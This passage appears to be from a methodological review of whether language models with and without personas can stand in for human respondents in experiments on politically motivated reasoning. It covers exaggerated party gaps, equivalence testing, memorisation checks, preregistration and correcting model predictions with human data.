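GPT-4o mini reached the human level in the drilling and DREAM Act experiment once it could write out its reasons, so asking for only numbers partly explains the weak link between argument ratings and opinions. With the main prompt, o3-mini, one of the reasoning models, which work through the question before answering, scored 0.674 and 0.66.

The human figures may also be somewhat too high to be a fair standard for the models. A group that happens to contain more conservatives will probably support the DREAM Act less and rate the arguments for it lower, so chance differences between groups push the two averages in the same direction. Replies from a single model without a persona do not differ in this way, so its tau could be lower even if it used arguments just as people do.

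Pate and colleagues also compared the models' ratings of the arguments with people's ratings. In the drilling and DREAM Act experiment, where the arguments varied between strong and weak, tau ranged from 0.225 to 0.523 and was significant for six of seven models. In the tax and education experiment, where the arguments about each policy stayed the same across conditions and only the surrounding information changed, tau ranged from −0.079 to 0.18. Both sets of figures again mix two policies, but the contrast suggests that the models judged the content of arguments somewhat as people did but did not respond to party positions and personal stakes in the same way.

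When only the argument in favour was strong, a respondent who recognised strong arguments should have rated it well above the argument against. On drilling, o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 largely showed this pattern, but most models did not. On the DREAM Act, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Pate and colleagues reason that a model incapable of motivated reasoning should have identified the stronger argument accurately. That follows only if any impartial reader would agree with the original researchers about what makes an argument strong.

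### Old models and older respondents

All ten models are small or old. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and GPT-4o mini from July 2024. The two Qwen models have only about seven and eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The most recent model, Mistral Small 4, is from March 2026 and is also small for its time. Larger and newer models might match people's responses more closely or refuse more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the newer ones, gave too few answers to compare with people's.

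Developers can also withdraw a model before anyone checks a result obtained with it. Pate and colleagues had considered o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the developers were retiring all three. Researchers can repeat a human experiment with new participants, but they cannot collect new replies from a withdrawn model.

The four human studies were published between 2013 and 2016, so the models' training data may contain discussions of the policies, and perhaps the papers themselves. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because a model that had memorised the results should have matched people better, though it would be a serious concern if a model had succeeded. The age of the human answers matters more here, because text written since then reflects another decade of argument about immigration, energy and the parties. A model that perfectly imitated Americans of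 2024 might not resemble the original participants. A fair test would give the same questionnaire to a new human sample.

### Motives that require a party

If a model has no party, a prompt cannot tell it that its own party supports a bill. In 41 of the 73 conditions, the directional goal is supposed to come at least partly from belonging to a party. Nine of these are in the energy law experiment, where six present an endorsement from the participant's own party or the other one, and three ask participants to justify their party affiliation. The remaining 32 are in the other two party experiments and report where the parties stand.

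Pate and colleagues compare the models with Democrats where they can, but this does not solve the problem, because someone can agree with Democrats on many policies without wanting to side with them. If a model's opinion does not change when it is told that Democrats support the energy law, the result counts as a failure to behave like a Democrat. But the nearest human equivalent to the model may be someone who belongs to no party, and little or no change could be normal for that person.

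The science experiment avoids the problem because it mentions no parties. But its measure was the share of answers of 5 or higher, and nearly all the models' answers were that favourable in every condition, which left little room to detect whether the messages changed them. A model whose answers fell from 7 to 5 after reading politicized information would have shown no change. The near-unanimous support also fails to represent the public, and a researcher who used these models to estimate support for fracking would be badly misled.

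Pate and colleagues also used the science experiment to test whether personas would help. They chose it because it had the most room for improvement and because the demographic make-up of its sample had been published. They told the models to answer as people with a specified gender, race, age, education, income, party, ideology, and level of interest in politics and energy. The personas changed the models' answers, but every tau with the human results was below 0.24, and none was significant.

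This is some evidence that demographic descriptions do not make a model respond to scientific messages as people do. The experiment included no party endorsements, so it could not test whether personas follow their own party. The most direct test of directional motivated reasoning would be to tell a model it is a Democrat or a Republican and then repeat the energy law experiment. Pate and colleagues did not run this test. They contrast their results with those of *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, in which Dash, Reymond and colleagues gave models identities to protect.

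## Language models with assigned identities and with different training

The models had no party affiliation when Pate and colleagues repeated the three experiments on party, but a persona can give them one. When models with personas get the same materials as people, their answers often change in the same direction as people's. But the changes are frequently too large, and they depend on the wrong characteristics of the respondent. Chat-trained models with personas also exaggerate the differences between the parties and make members of each party too alike, while models without chat training tend to make the parties too similar.

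Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the method popular in 2023 with *Out of One, Many*, which found that prompts describing a person's demographics could reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues showed that samples simulated this way can misrepresent both the public and the groups within it. In several studies, including one by Dash, Reymond and colleagues, assigning a persona changed how a model handled information. But Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* that these changes may not match the variation among real people.

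### The same treatment for people and personas

In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of them, each headline came with a label giving an AI system's assessment of its accuracy. The researchers created a prompt for every human rating, containing the headline, any label, and a persona with the participant's political affiliation and any other available details.

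People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.70 points lower than politically neutral ones, and headlines that favoured the other side 1.20 points lower, a gap of 0.50 points between congenial and uncongenial headlines. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Google's much smaller Gemma 2, and about zero for Llama 3.2, the smallest of the three models. GPT-5.2's result is encouraging, but this was not a matched-information design, because the congenial and uncongenial headlines differed in content.

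The labels raised people's ratings slightly, accounting for about 0.3 per cent of the variation. The figure was 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2, 0.1 per cent for Gemma and 17 per cent for Llama. Too little variation in ratings inflates this figure, as it inflates d, and may explain some of Llama's excess. The labels' effect depended on political affiliation about four times as much in Gemma's answers as in people's. All three models identified fairly well which headlines' ratings would change most, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.86.

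In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) found a larger mismatch. They showed 176 Republicans ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster. Each headline appeared at random in its original form or as edited by OpenAI's o3-mini, which replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". They then used the same model to simulate all 176 people, giving each persona the matching participant's age, gender and race, scores for trust in the media and attachment to conservatives as a group, and familiarity with each topic.

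The milder words made no detectable difference to people, but they improved every rating by the simulated Republicans. Five other models, including GPT-5, also showed effects on all four ratings. In a second experiment, o3-mini rewrote whole headlines in a style closer to how conservatives write. The rewritten headlines did affect real Republicans, though less than they affected simulated ones.

| Effect of rewriting on Republicans' ratings, in scale points | People | Simulated by o3-mini |
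|---|---|---|
| Milder words: bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Milder words: trustworthiness | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Milder words: openness to the view | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| New framing: bias against conservatives | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| New framing: trustworthiness | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| New framing: openness to the view | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The models also mispredicted who would respond, so a campaign that used them to choose its audience would probably have chosen the wrong one. In the second experiment, rewriting the headlines increased trust in them most among people who distrusted the media, but among the Republicans simulated by o3-mini, it increased trust most for personas that trusted the media. All six models also showed larger effects on trust for personas strongly attached to their political group, a pattern that did not appear among people. Three of the models predicted that liberals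 would react badly to the new framing, but real liberals did not.

The mismatch may arise partly because the models gave too little weight to how familiar readers were with a topic. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity raised people's trust in a headline by 0.87 points. It raised the simulated Republicans' trust by 0.03 points, although their personas included the familiarity ratings.

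Proma and colleagues tested "digital twins", personas that each copy one real participant. The 341 participants rated their agreement with statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings, and could then revise their own. Twelve models repeated these steps using the participants' demographic details and personality scores. Even with the best model, the twins' first ratings correlated with the real participants' at only 0.31.

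The twins changed their ratings more than people did. Proma and colleagues measured conformity by correlating how far a respondent started from the others with how far the respondent then moved towards them. This correlation was about 0.32 among people and higher in 11 of the 12 models. But both quantities depend on the first rating, so a respondent who randomly picks an unusual first rating and then a more typical second one will seem to have followed the others. The researchers had set the models to answer with more randomness than usual, which could explain part of their extra conformity. If the extra conformity is real, simulated partisans may move towards uncongenial opinions too easily.

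### Exaggerated parties and missing variation

A chat-trained model tends to give the answer most typical of people who match the few facts in its persona. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) repeatedly asked the same personas the same questions. On more than half of the questions in a public opinion benchmark, a persona gave the same answer each time.

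Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats support a bill and 60 per cent of Republicans oppose it. If a model always returns the more common answer, every simulated Democrat will support the bill and every simulated Republican will oppose it. The gap in support between the parties grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

With more answer options, a model can get the party averages right but the individual answers wrong. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, Democrats average 5 and Republicans 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each party. A model that reproduces both averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises d from 1.3 to 4. If the parties are the same size, the share of variation in the answers that party explains rises from 31 to 80 per cent. Hardly any of the simulated Democrats answer like Republicans, although many real Democrats do.

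*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) included a question about whether a party's supporters would undermine democracy to win. Partisans expect this of the other party more than its own supporters do. On one version of this gap, GPT-4o scored 0.460, close to the human figure of 0.445. But its answers varied only about half as much, so its effect size (d) was 3.6, compared with 1.9 for humans.

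The averages are often wrong as well. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. The table shows their results on 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 would match the human sample.

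| Simulated figure divided by human figure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between party averages | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

Real people often combine liberal and conservative views, such as a liberal view on climate and a conservative one on taxes, but the simulated respondents did so too rarely. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the least realistic on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other models answered them separately, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, these results don't show that more advanced models solve the problem.

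Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reached the same conclusion with four models from Anthropic and Meta. People's political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 per cent among people and up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated this link at least as much as the smallest one.

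Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models added anything to the demographic facts in the prompt. They built a simple table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. It correctly predicted 59 per cent of individual answers to the American questions, and no model did better. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, the table was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for models asked for a single answer.

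Language models' answers also vary too little outside politics. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models against a 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The experiment was unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Several models came fairly close to the average number of packets people would buy under each of 12 promotions. But predicting the same overall human distribution for every promotion came closer to the full range of answers. That prediction was off by 0.64 packets on average, compared with 1.47 for the best model. The models did much better at predicting which brand people would choose.

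### Giving each persona its own opinions

Bang and colleagues found that making the answers more random, or telling the model that real people hold mixed views, reduces the excessive agreement between issues but makes each simulated person inconsistent. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, 8 per cent of their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. When Qwen simulated respondents with these changes, 15 to 18 per cent of its answers did. A researcher who surveyed these simulated respondents before and after a message would see many changes of mind that the message had not caused.

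Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting differences from its party by randomly assigning it a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and views on particular issues that were more liberal or more conservative than its party's. Personas with little interest in politics departed from their party most often, as political scientists have found among real voters. The researchers then made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the overall results to match published figures for each party.

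On Qwen, these personas crossed the midpoint 7 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. When the researchers compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs came closest to the human correlations between issues on all three surveys, with both Qwen and Gemma. But the adjustment guarantees correct party averages, so those averages are not evidence that the model can predict each party's views. The adjustment also requires survey results from the population being simulated.

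The new personas still overreacted to messages. In an experiment on federal spending, people read short news-style passages about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy. The passages changed their opinions on the related kind of spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was 0.64 on Qwen's ordinary personas and between 0.39 and 0.48 on the new ones. The models largely reproduced the pattern of which passages affected which opinions, with a correlation above 0.8. A simulation like this could help a researcher choose between messages, but it would greatly overstate their effects.

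### Models fine-tuned on human answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on a particular kind of data, such as answers from past surveys. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows that this can restore some variation. Across 22 questions, the average variance was 0.10 for human answers, 0.06 for an ordinary model's answers, and 0.09 for those of two fine-tuned models. But fine-tuning did not improve the ranking of the questions by their average answer, and every model's distribution of answers still differed detectably from the human one on at least 20 of the 22 questions.

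In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on experiments instead of ordinary surveys. They collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, nearly all with nationally representative samples. Each training example contained a participant's demographics, the material they saw, the question and their answer.

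After fine-tuning, their best model's predictions for experiments it had not seen were 26 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers than before, and 13 per cent closer than GPT-4o's. When the training data included some conditions of an experiment, predictions for its other conditions improved by 71 per cent. That improvement mainly helps researchers who have already run part of their experiment on people.

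A model that matches people's answers more closely may not estimate a treatment's effect any better. Suppose a party endorsement raises support for a bill by 0.10 standard deviations. A model that predicts the same answers with and without the endorsement could be off by only 0.05 in each condition and still show no effect. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers would have to compare the model's differences between conditions with people's, separately for each party.

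Results may also depend heavily on the task. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes Centaur, a model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments. Fine-tuning consistently improved its accuracy, but Centaur explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in human behaviour on some tasks and more than 90 per cent on others.

### Models without chat training

Centaur and the models that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned were all chat-trained before fine-tuning, which may remove variation. Jang and colleagues found that chat-trained models simulated survey answers worse than their pretrained-only versions in every model family the researchers could compare. The difference grew with each stage of chat training.

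Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three pretrained-only models with their chat-trained versions. They simulated interviews on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey, with personas such as a Democrat, a very conservative person or a Protestant. A second model sorted the free-text replies into the survey's answer options.

Differences between groups were about 70 per cent as large as in humans in the pretrained-only models, and about twice as large as in humans in the chat-trained versions. The pretrained-only models also better reproduced which groups resemble each other, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 with the human pattern, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the chat-trained versions. Because the two versions of each model shared the same pretraining, this is the best evidence here that chat training exaggerates group differences.

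The pretrained-only models were still not accurate, though. On one of the two measures of error, they did better than assuming that every answer was equally common in only 11 of 21 comparisons. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of simulated human behaviour, found that pretrained-only models were generally more accurate than chat-trained models when people disagreed widely, and less accurate when most people agreed.

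Chat-trained models generally did better when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked them to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Jang and colleagues found that asking for the whole distribution more than halved the error compared with adding up answers from personas. So a chat-trained model may estimate that Republicans hold a range of opinions and still give nearly every simulated Republican the same one. Estimated percentages could be enough to predict a poll, but they don't provide individual respondents whose ratings and opinions a researcher can compare.

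Kang and colleagues gave pretrained-only models fuller identities by having them write long life stories. A model answered a series of open questions about a person's life, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or made no sense. The researchers produced about 40,000 stories and matched them to real survey respondents by demographics. Longer and more consistent stories brought the simulated answers closer to human ones.

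They then asked the simulated partisans how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded each party's members were. Each party's human supporters rated its members much higher than its opponents did, with a d of about 2.2 for both parties. Five pretrained-only models given life stories showed gaps of 0.8 to 1.6. When the prompt contained only a list of demographic questions and answers, the gaps were no larger than 0.63 and sometimes close to zero. GPT-4o, given life stories and notes by simulated experts, showed gaps of 3.6 and 3.8.

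In these figures, the partisan difference is again too small without chat training and too large with it. The comparison with GPT-4o is less controlled than the one between matched pairs, because the GPT-4o results also came from a different method. Still, the life stories made the answers of pretrained-only models considerably more partisan without making everyone in a party answer alike.

None of these studies gave a pretrained-only model a matched-information test, such as the same death penalty study with its result reversed. Party ratings cannot replace this test, because someone can dislike Republicans and still judge a study fairly when its result favours them. Simulated partisans weakly attached to their party might well show too little bias in such a test, but they could also show none.

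## What a simulated respondent would have to reproduce

A language model that stands in for survey respondents has to reproduce differences between conditions, such as the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial studies. It can fail to do this even when its individual answers are realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that covered 62 countries. Three models predicted individual answers with an average error only 7 per cent larger than that of regressions fitted to human data. But when they estimated how much each intervention changed people's answers, their errors were about twice as large as the regressions'. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10.

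### The test

A researcher has to give the model a political side. To check that party causes the bias, the researcher can write pairs of personas that differ only in party and put both through every condition; the direction of the bias should reverse between the two. To check the size of the bias, the researcher needs a sample of personas with a realistic mix of traits, because real Democrats and Republicans differ in much besides party.

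| Design | Human result | What simulated respondents must show | What would count as failure | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same material, favouring either side | Each side rates the congenial version higher, by about d = 0.5 | A preference of similar size on left and right, averaged over many topics | No preference, a preference on one side only, or a d of 0.5 that reflects tiny differences between near-identical answers | Firm, though the average may be somewhat high |
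| Evidence for or against, with comparison groups | Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both move towards the evidence, by about 1 point in 7 on deterrence | Modest movement towards the evidence on both sides | Either side moves away, or neither moves | Firm |
| Party endorsements | People are 12 points in 100 more likely to back a ballot measure when their own party endorses it and not the other | A shift towards the party, larger when the prompt describes polarized parties | No shift, or nearly every partisan following the party | Firm on direction; the size varies widely |
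| Endorsement plus accuracy prompt | Opinions of the energy law return to the control group's level | An endorsement effect that the prompt removes | The same effect with and without the prompt, or no effect in either case | Limited to one experiment |
| Gun control data table and similar tables | About half of answers are correct, with 9.3 points more correct when the result is congenial | A similar error rate and a similar gap | Nearly every answer correct, or no gap | Firm that a gap exists; it varies by topic |
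| Data table, by numeracy | Numerate people do better whichever side the result favours | The same | A gap that widens steeply with numeracy | Disputed |
| Messages that carry no information about their source | People trust welcome messages 9 points more | A gap of about 9 points | No gap, or near-certainty that welcome messages are true | Fairly firm: one design, repeated once |
| Order of information | Knowing one's side before reading adds 4.7 points when people must argue for it; seeing party endorsements first adds nothing detectable | An order effect for arguing only | An order effect for both, or for neither | Limited to two experiments in one paper |
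| Unpaid and paid answers | Congenial errors exceed uncongenial ones by 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 with it | The unpaid figure to replace a survey, the paid figure to estimate beliefs | One figure used for both purposes | Disputed in size |
| Variation within a party | Many partisans hold some of the other side's views | Human-sized standard deviations and links between issues | Members of a party who answer almost alike | Firm |
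| Missing answers | No human figure needed | Refusals unrelated to the condition | More refusals in one condition than in another | Does not depend on human data |

Researchers should report a model's results on the disputed rows but not use them to decide whether it passes or fails. The numeracy row needs particular care because Stagnaro and colleagues would score the same model differently from the original experimenters. The data from Stagnaro and colleagues also add a less contentious requirement. After accounting for politics, they found that people were still 6 points more likely to read the table correctly if the answer agreed with what they already believed about the topic. Simulated respondents should show the influence of both politics and prior beliefs.

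Pate and colleagues used a lenient exclusion rule for missing answers, which allowed a model to leave out up to a tenth of the expected replies in each condition. If the remaining replies average 4 on a seven-point scale, the missing tenth could shift the average by up to 0.3 points. That is about as much as one study that challenged their view lowered death penalty supporters' support for it.

Some rows also depend on what is in the model's prompt when it answers. People who give an opinion, read something and give their opinion again usually remember their first answer. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) turns published studies into programs that present material and ask questions one step at a time. By default, each simulated participant's earlier material and answers stay in the prompt, but the researcher can ask a question without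 adding it. The order experiments need this step-by-step procedure, because a single prompt would give the model all the information at once.

### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often treat a non-significant difference between a model and people as a match, a standard that is easier to meet with fewer replies. Suppose a researcher gives the data table to 200 simulated partisans, half of whom see a congenial result, and finds no political gap, while the human gap is 9.3 points. With so few replies, the simulated gap has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about 7 points, so its difference from the human gap is not significant (p = 0.21). The same is true of any simulated gap between about −5 and 24 points.

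An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two match. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, which is the largest difference from the human result that would not matter for the intended use. The simulation passes only if the data rule out any larger difference, in either direction. In practice, this means that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin. If E is the simulated effect minus the human effect, the condition is

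|E| + 1.645 × √(SE_M² + SE_H²) < margin

where SE_M and SE_H are the standard errors of the model's effect and the human effect. A researcher can make SE_M as small as desired by collecting more replies from the model, but this does nothing to SE_H.

The human gap on the data table is 9.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.2 to 13.5. Dividing the interval's width, 8.3, by 3.92 gives a standard error of 2.12 points, and multiplying that by 1.645 gives 3.5. Even if a model produced a gap of exactly 9.3 points in millions of replies, nobody could show that it matched people to within less than 3.5 points. The table assumes an unlimited number of simulated replies. A perfect simulation here is one whose gap equals the true population gap, which may not be exactly 9.3.

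| Margin, in percentage points | Simulated gaps that pass | Chance that a perfect simulation passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0% |
| 5 | 7.8 to 10.8 | 53% |
| 7 | 5.8 to 12.8 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.8 to 15.8 | Over 99% |
| 13 | −0.2 to 18.8 | Over 99% |

A margin of 7 points seems a reasonable compromise, though a model with less than two-thirds of the human bias would still pass. For a stricter test, researchers would need about 7,100 human participants instead of 2,355 to lower the limit from 3.5 points to 2.

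The 13-point margin is useless because a model whose answers did not depend on politics would predict no effect and still pass. A prediction of no effect passes whenever the margin exceeds the human effect plus 1.645 times its standard error, and that sum is 12.8 points here. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) recommends checking for this before running any simulation.

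They applied the check to GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from 51 survey experiments, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 effects. Predicting no effect every time would have passed on 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 passed. The other 16 are better evidence for GPT-4, because a prediction of no effect failed on them. A model with equally noisy predictions but no response to the experiments would be expected to pass on only one or two of these.

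This problem matters most when the human effect is close to zero, as with the order of party endorsements. A model that always ignored order would pass that part of the test, so the researcher must also require the order effect that people show when they have to argue for a side. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated an experiment in which 4,003 people in the US either did or did not read that 79 per cent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed people's intentions to speak up, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the equivalence test on this measure. But the message raised people's estimates of others' support by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 in the simulation.

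The margin should depend on what the simulation is for. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether models can replace human annotators, instead sets it at a fraction of the usual disagreement between humans, such as half. That rule does not work for the data table, because the gaps in two human samples of 2,355 would typically differ by about 3 points, and half of that is well below 3.5 points, the smallest margin anyone could demonstrate.

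### Results the model may have memorized

A model may reproduce a published experiment because its training data included the paper. This risk is high for the data table because Stagnaro and colleagues used the same four numbers as the original study. A model could therefore give the published result from memory but respond quite differently to a new table.

Researchers can question a model to test for prior exposure to the research. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) checks whether a model can name the phenomenon under study and explain how it works. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a model receives a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and estimates the effect size. The researchers flag the paper as possibly memorized if the estimate is within 0.05 of the published d.

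Neither check is conclusive. A model could guess a typical effect size without having seen the paper, or fail to state a result that still influences its answers. A model can also recognise an experiment without recalling its result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the global warming experiment in all 20 attempts by Shao and colleagues, but never reproduced the 79 per cent figure when asked for it without a persona.

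A better safeguard is to use human results that were not public when the model's training data ended. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 American survey experiments. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, so memorization probably does not explain GPT-4's success at ranking effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of 53 studies comparing models with people found only the GPT-4 study had tested predictions on new material.

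To test for political bias, researchers could write new data tables and use ballot measures that have only just qualified. They would have to give the same materials to people and keep the results private until they had tested the model. Changing the numbers in an old table takes less work but is a weaker test, since the model may still recognise the design and produce the expected bias.

The claim that numeracy widens the political gap is much better known than the studies that failed to find this effect. A model whose simulated partisans show a dramatic widening may therefore have learned from descriptions of the original paper and not from how the public behaves. This would only be a warning sign, because the original paper may still be right about some topics.

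### Choosing the model and prompt in advance

To simulate a survey, a researcher must choose a model, a level of randomness, the details in each persona and the number of questions to ask at once. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used 252 combinations of these choices to try to reproduce the correlation between two questionnaires that 85 people had completed, one about racial preferences and one about whether people get what they deserve. The human correlation was 0.26, while the simulated ones ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

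Small changes had large effects. The most accurate combination gave a correlation of 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed this to −0.18. Cummins also repeated part of *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle and colleagues. In the original simulation, the pattern of links between survey answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins tried 66 new combinations, and the 53 that gave usable results had correlations from 0.23 to 0.84.

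Some of the spread in the experiment with 85 people reflects noise in the human data. When Cummins randomly split the participants into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a simulated correlation differed from the correlation in one half. But this noise makes it even riskier to choose the best-matching simulation after seeing the human data, because in 99.7 per cent of the splits at least one simulation came closer to one half of the participants than the other half did.

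Cummins then chose the best combination using half of the participants and tested it on the other half, where its error rose from 0.003 to 0.381. In a similar exercise with 500 people from the Argyle survey, agreement fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Using separate data to choose and test a prompt can therefore work, but not with a few dozen people.

The choice of prompt also depends on the criterion. Li and Ji selected prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers showed the model examples from similar people, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The error in Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of effects on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt meant to simulate political bias should already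 have reproduced a known political bias.

Cummins recommends stating the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success before generating any answers, and ideally preregistering them. For the political test, the plan should also fix the exact model version, the prompts, the number of replies, the equivalence margins and the treatment of refusals. Researchers should then use the same setup for every row of the test. If they could pick a new prompt for each row, they would soon get a pass by luck. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time.

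A model with downloadable weights is a safer choice, because developers can withdraw a commercial model even during a preregistered study, as happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. Researchers may also need to fill gaps in the human procedure, since papers often omit details. When 12 researchers used Liu and colleagues' tool to rebuild studies they knew, they had to review 98 points that the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory.

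### Treating models and people as interchangeable

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated answers to draw conclusions about people. One is to show that a model matches people in some experiments and then use the model alone in similar ones. The political test checks for such a match, but passing it would justify using the model alone only after a limited change, such as a switch to another set of ballot measures.

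Even that extension depends on two conditions. The model must not have been trained on the experiments used to check it, or its success on them will exaggerate how well it does on new ones. Its errors also must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, and high accuracy does not ensure this. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model assigned the correct label 90 per cent of the time, but a regression that used its labels was off by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

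Political experiments are especially prone to this problem. Suppose a model overstates Democrats' support for a bill by 0.2 points and understates Republicans' support by the same amount. In a sample with equal numbers of each, average support is exactly right, but the gap between the parties is 0.4 points too wide. Models given personas tend to make this kind of error, so accurate overall averages are weak evidence that a model can measure partisan bias.

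A researcher who uses simulated respondents only to decide which experiment to run on people can accept a looser match between simulated and human responses, because the human experiment will expose mistakes. False leads could still waste a lot of money. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

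### Correcting the model's answers with human data

The other route is to question some people as well and use their answers to correct the model's. This does not require the model to be accurate. In the version that Hullman and colleagues call prediction-powered inference, the corrected average is

Ȳ − λ(M₁ − M₂)

Here Ȳ is the average answer of n people, M₁ is the average of the model's predictions for those same people, and M₂ is the average of its predictions for N additional personas. The researcher chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. When λ = 0, the model's predictions drop out of the formula.

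Suppose 400 Democrats rate a bill 4.8 on average. The model predicts an average of 5.6 for them (M₁) and 5.4 for 10,000 other Democrats (M₂), and λ is 0.5. The corrected average is 4.8 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 4.7. The model overestimates the ratings by 0.8 points, but this error affects M₁ and M₂ alike and cancels out. The remaining difference of 0.2 suggests that the 400 people are slightly more favourable than Democrats in general. To estimate partisan bias, the researcher would correct the averages for congenial and uncongenial material separately and then subtract one from the other.

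The method assumes that the human participants and the further personas represent the same population, or that the researcher can reweight them so that they do. It also assumes that the model did not train on the participants' answers, and that both samples are large enough for the usual statistical approximations to hold. If the participants are online volunteers with unusually strong party loyalties, the formula will not make them representative.

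One other version sets λ to 1, which can make the result noisier than the human data alone if the model predicts poorly. Another estimates the model's error for each kind of persona and subtracts it, which works only if the researcher estimates those errors well.

The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between the model's predictions and the same people's answers. With the best λ and many more personas than people, the variance of the estimated average is multiplied by 1 − r². Proma and colleagues tested digital twins whose ratings correlated at 0.31 with real participants' first ratings. At that level, 1,000 people plus the model would give about as much information as 1,106 people alone. To match 2,000 people alone, the correlation would have to be 0.71.

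Gains in practice have been similarly modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones made the data as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. A researcher could get part of this benefit without a language model by adjusting for party and other demographics. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when four versions of the correction improve precision in randomized experiments, and provide software for dividing a budget between human respondents and model predictions.

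Correction also needs human answers in every condition whose effect the researcher wants to estimate. It can therefore make an experiment on people cheaper, but it cannot predict how partisans would respond to an argument that no person has read.
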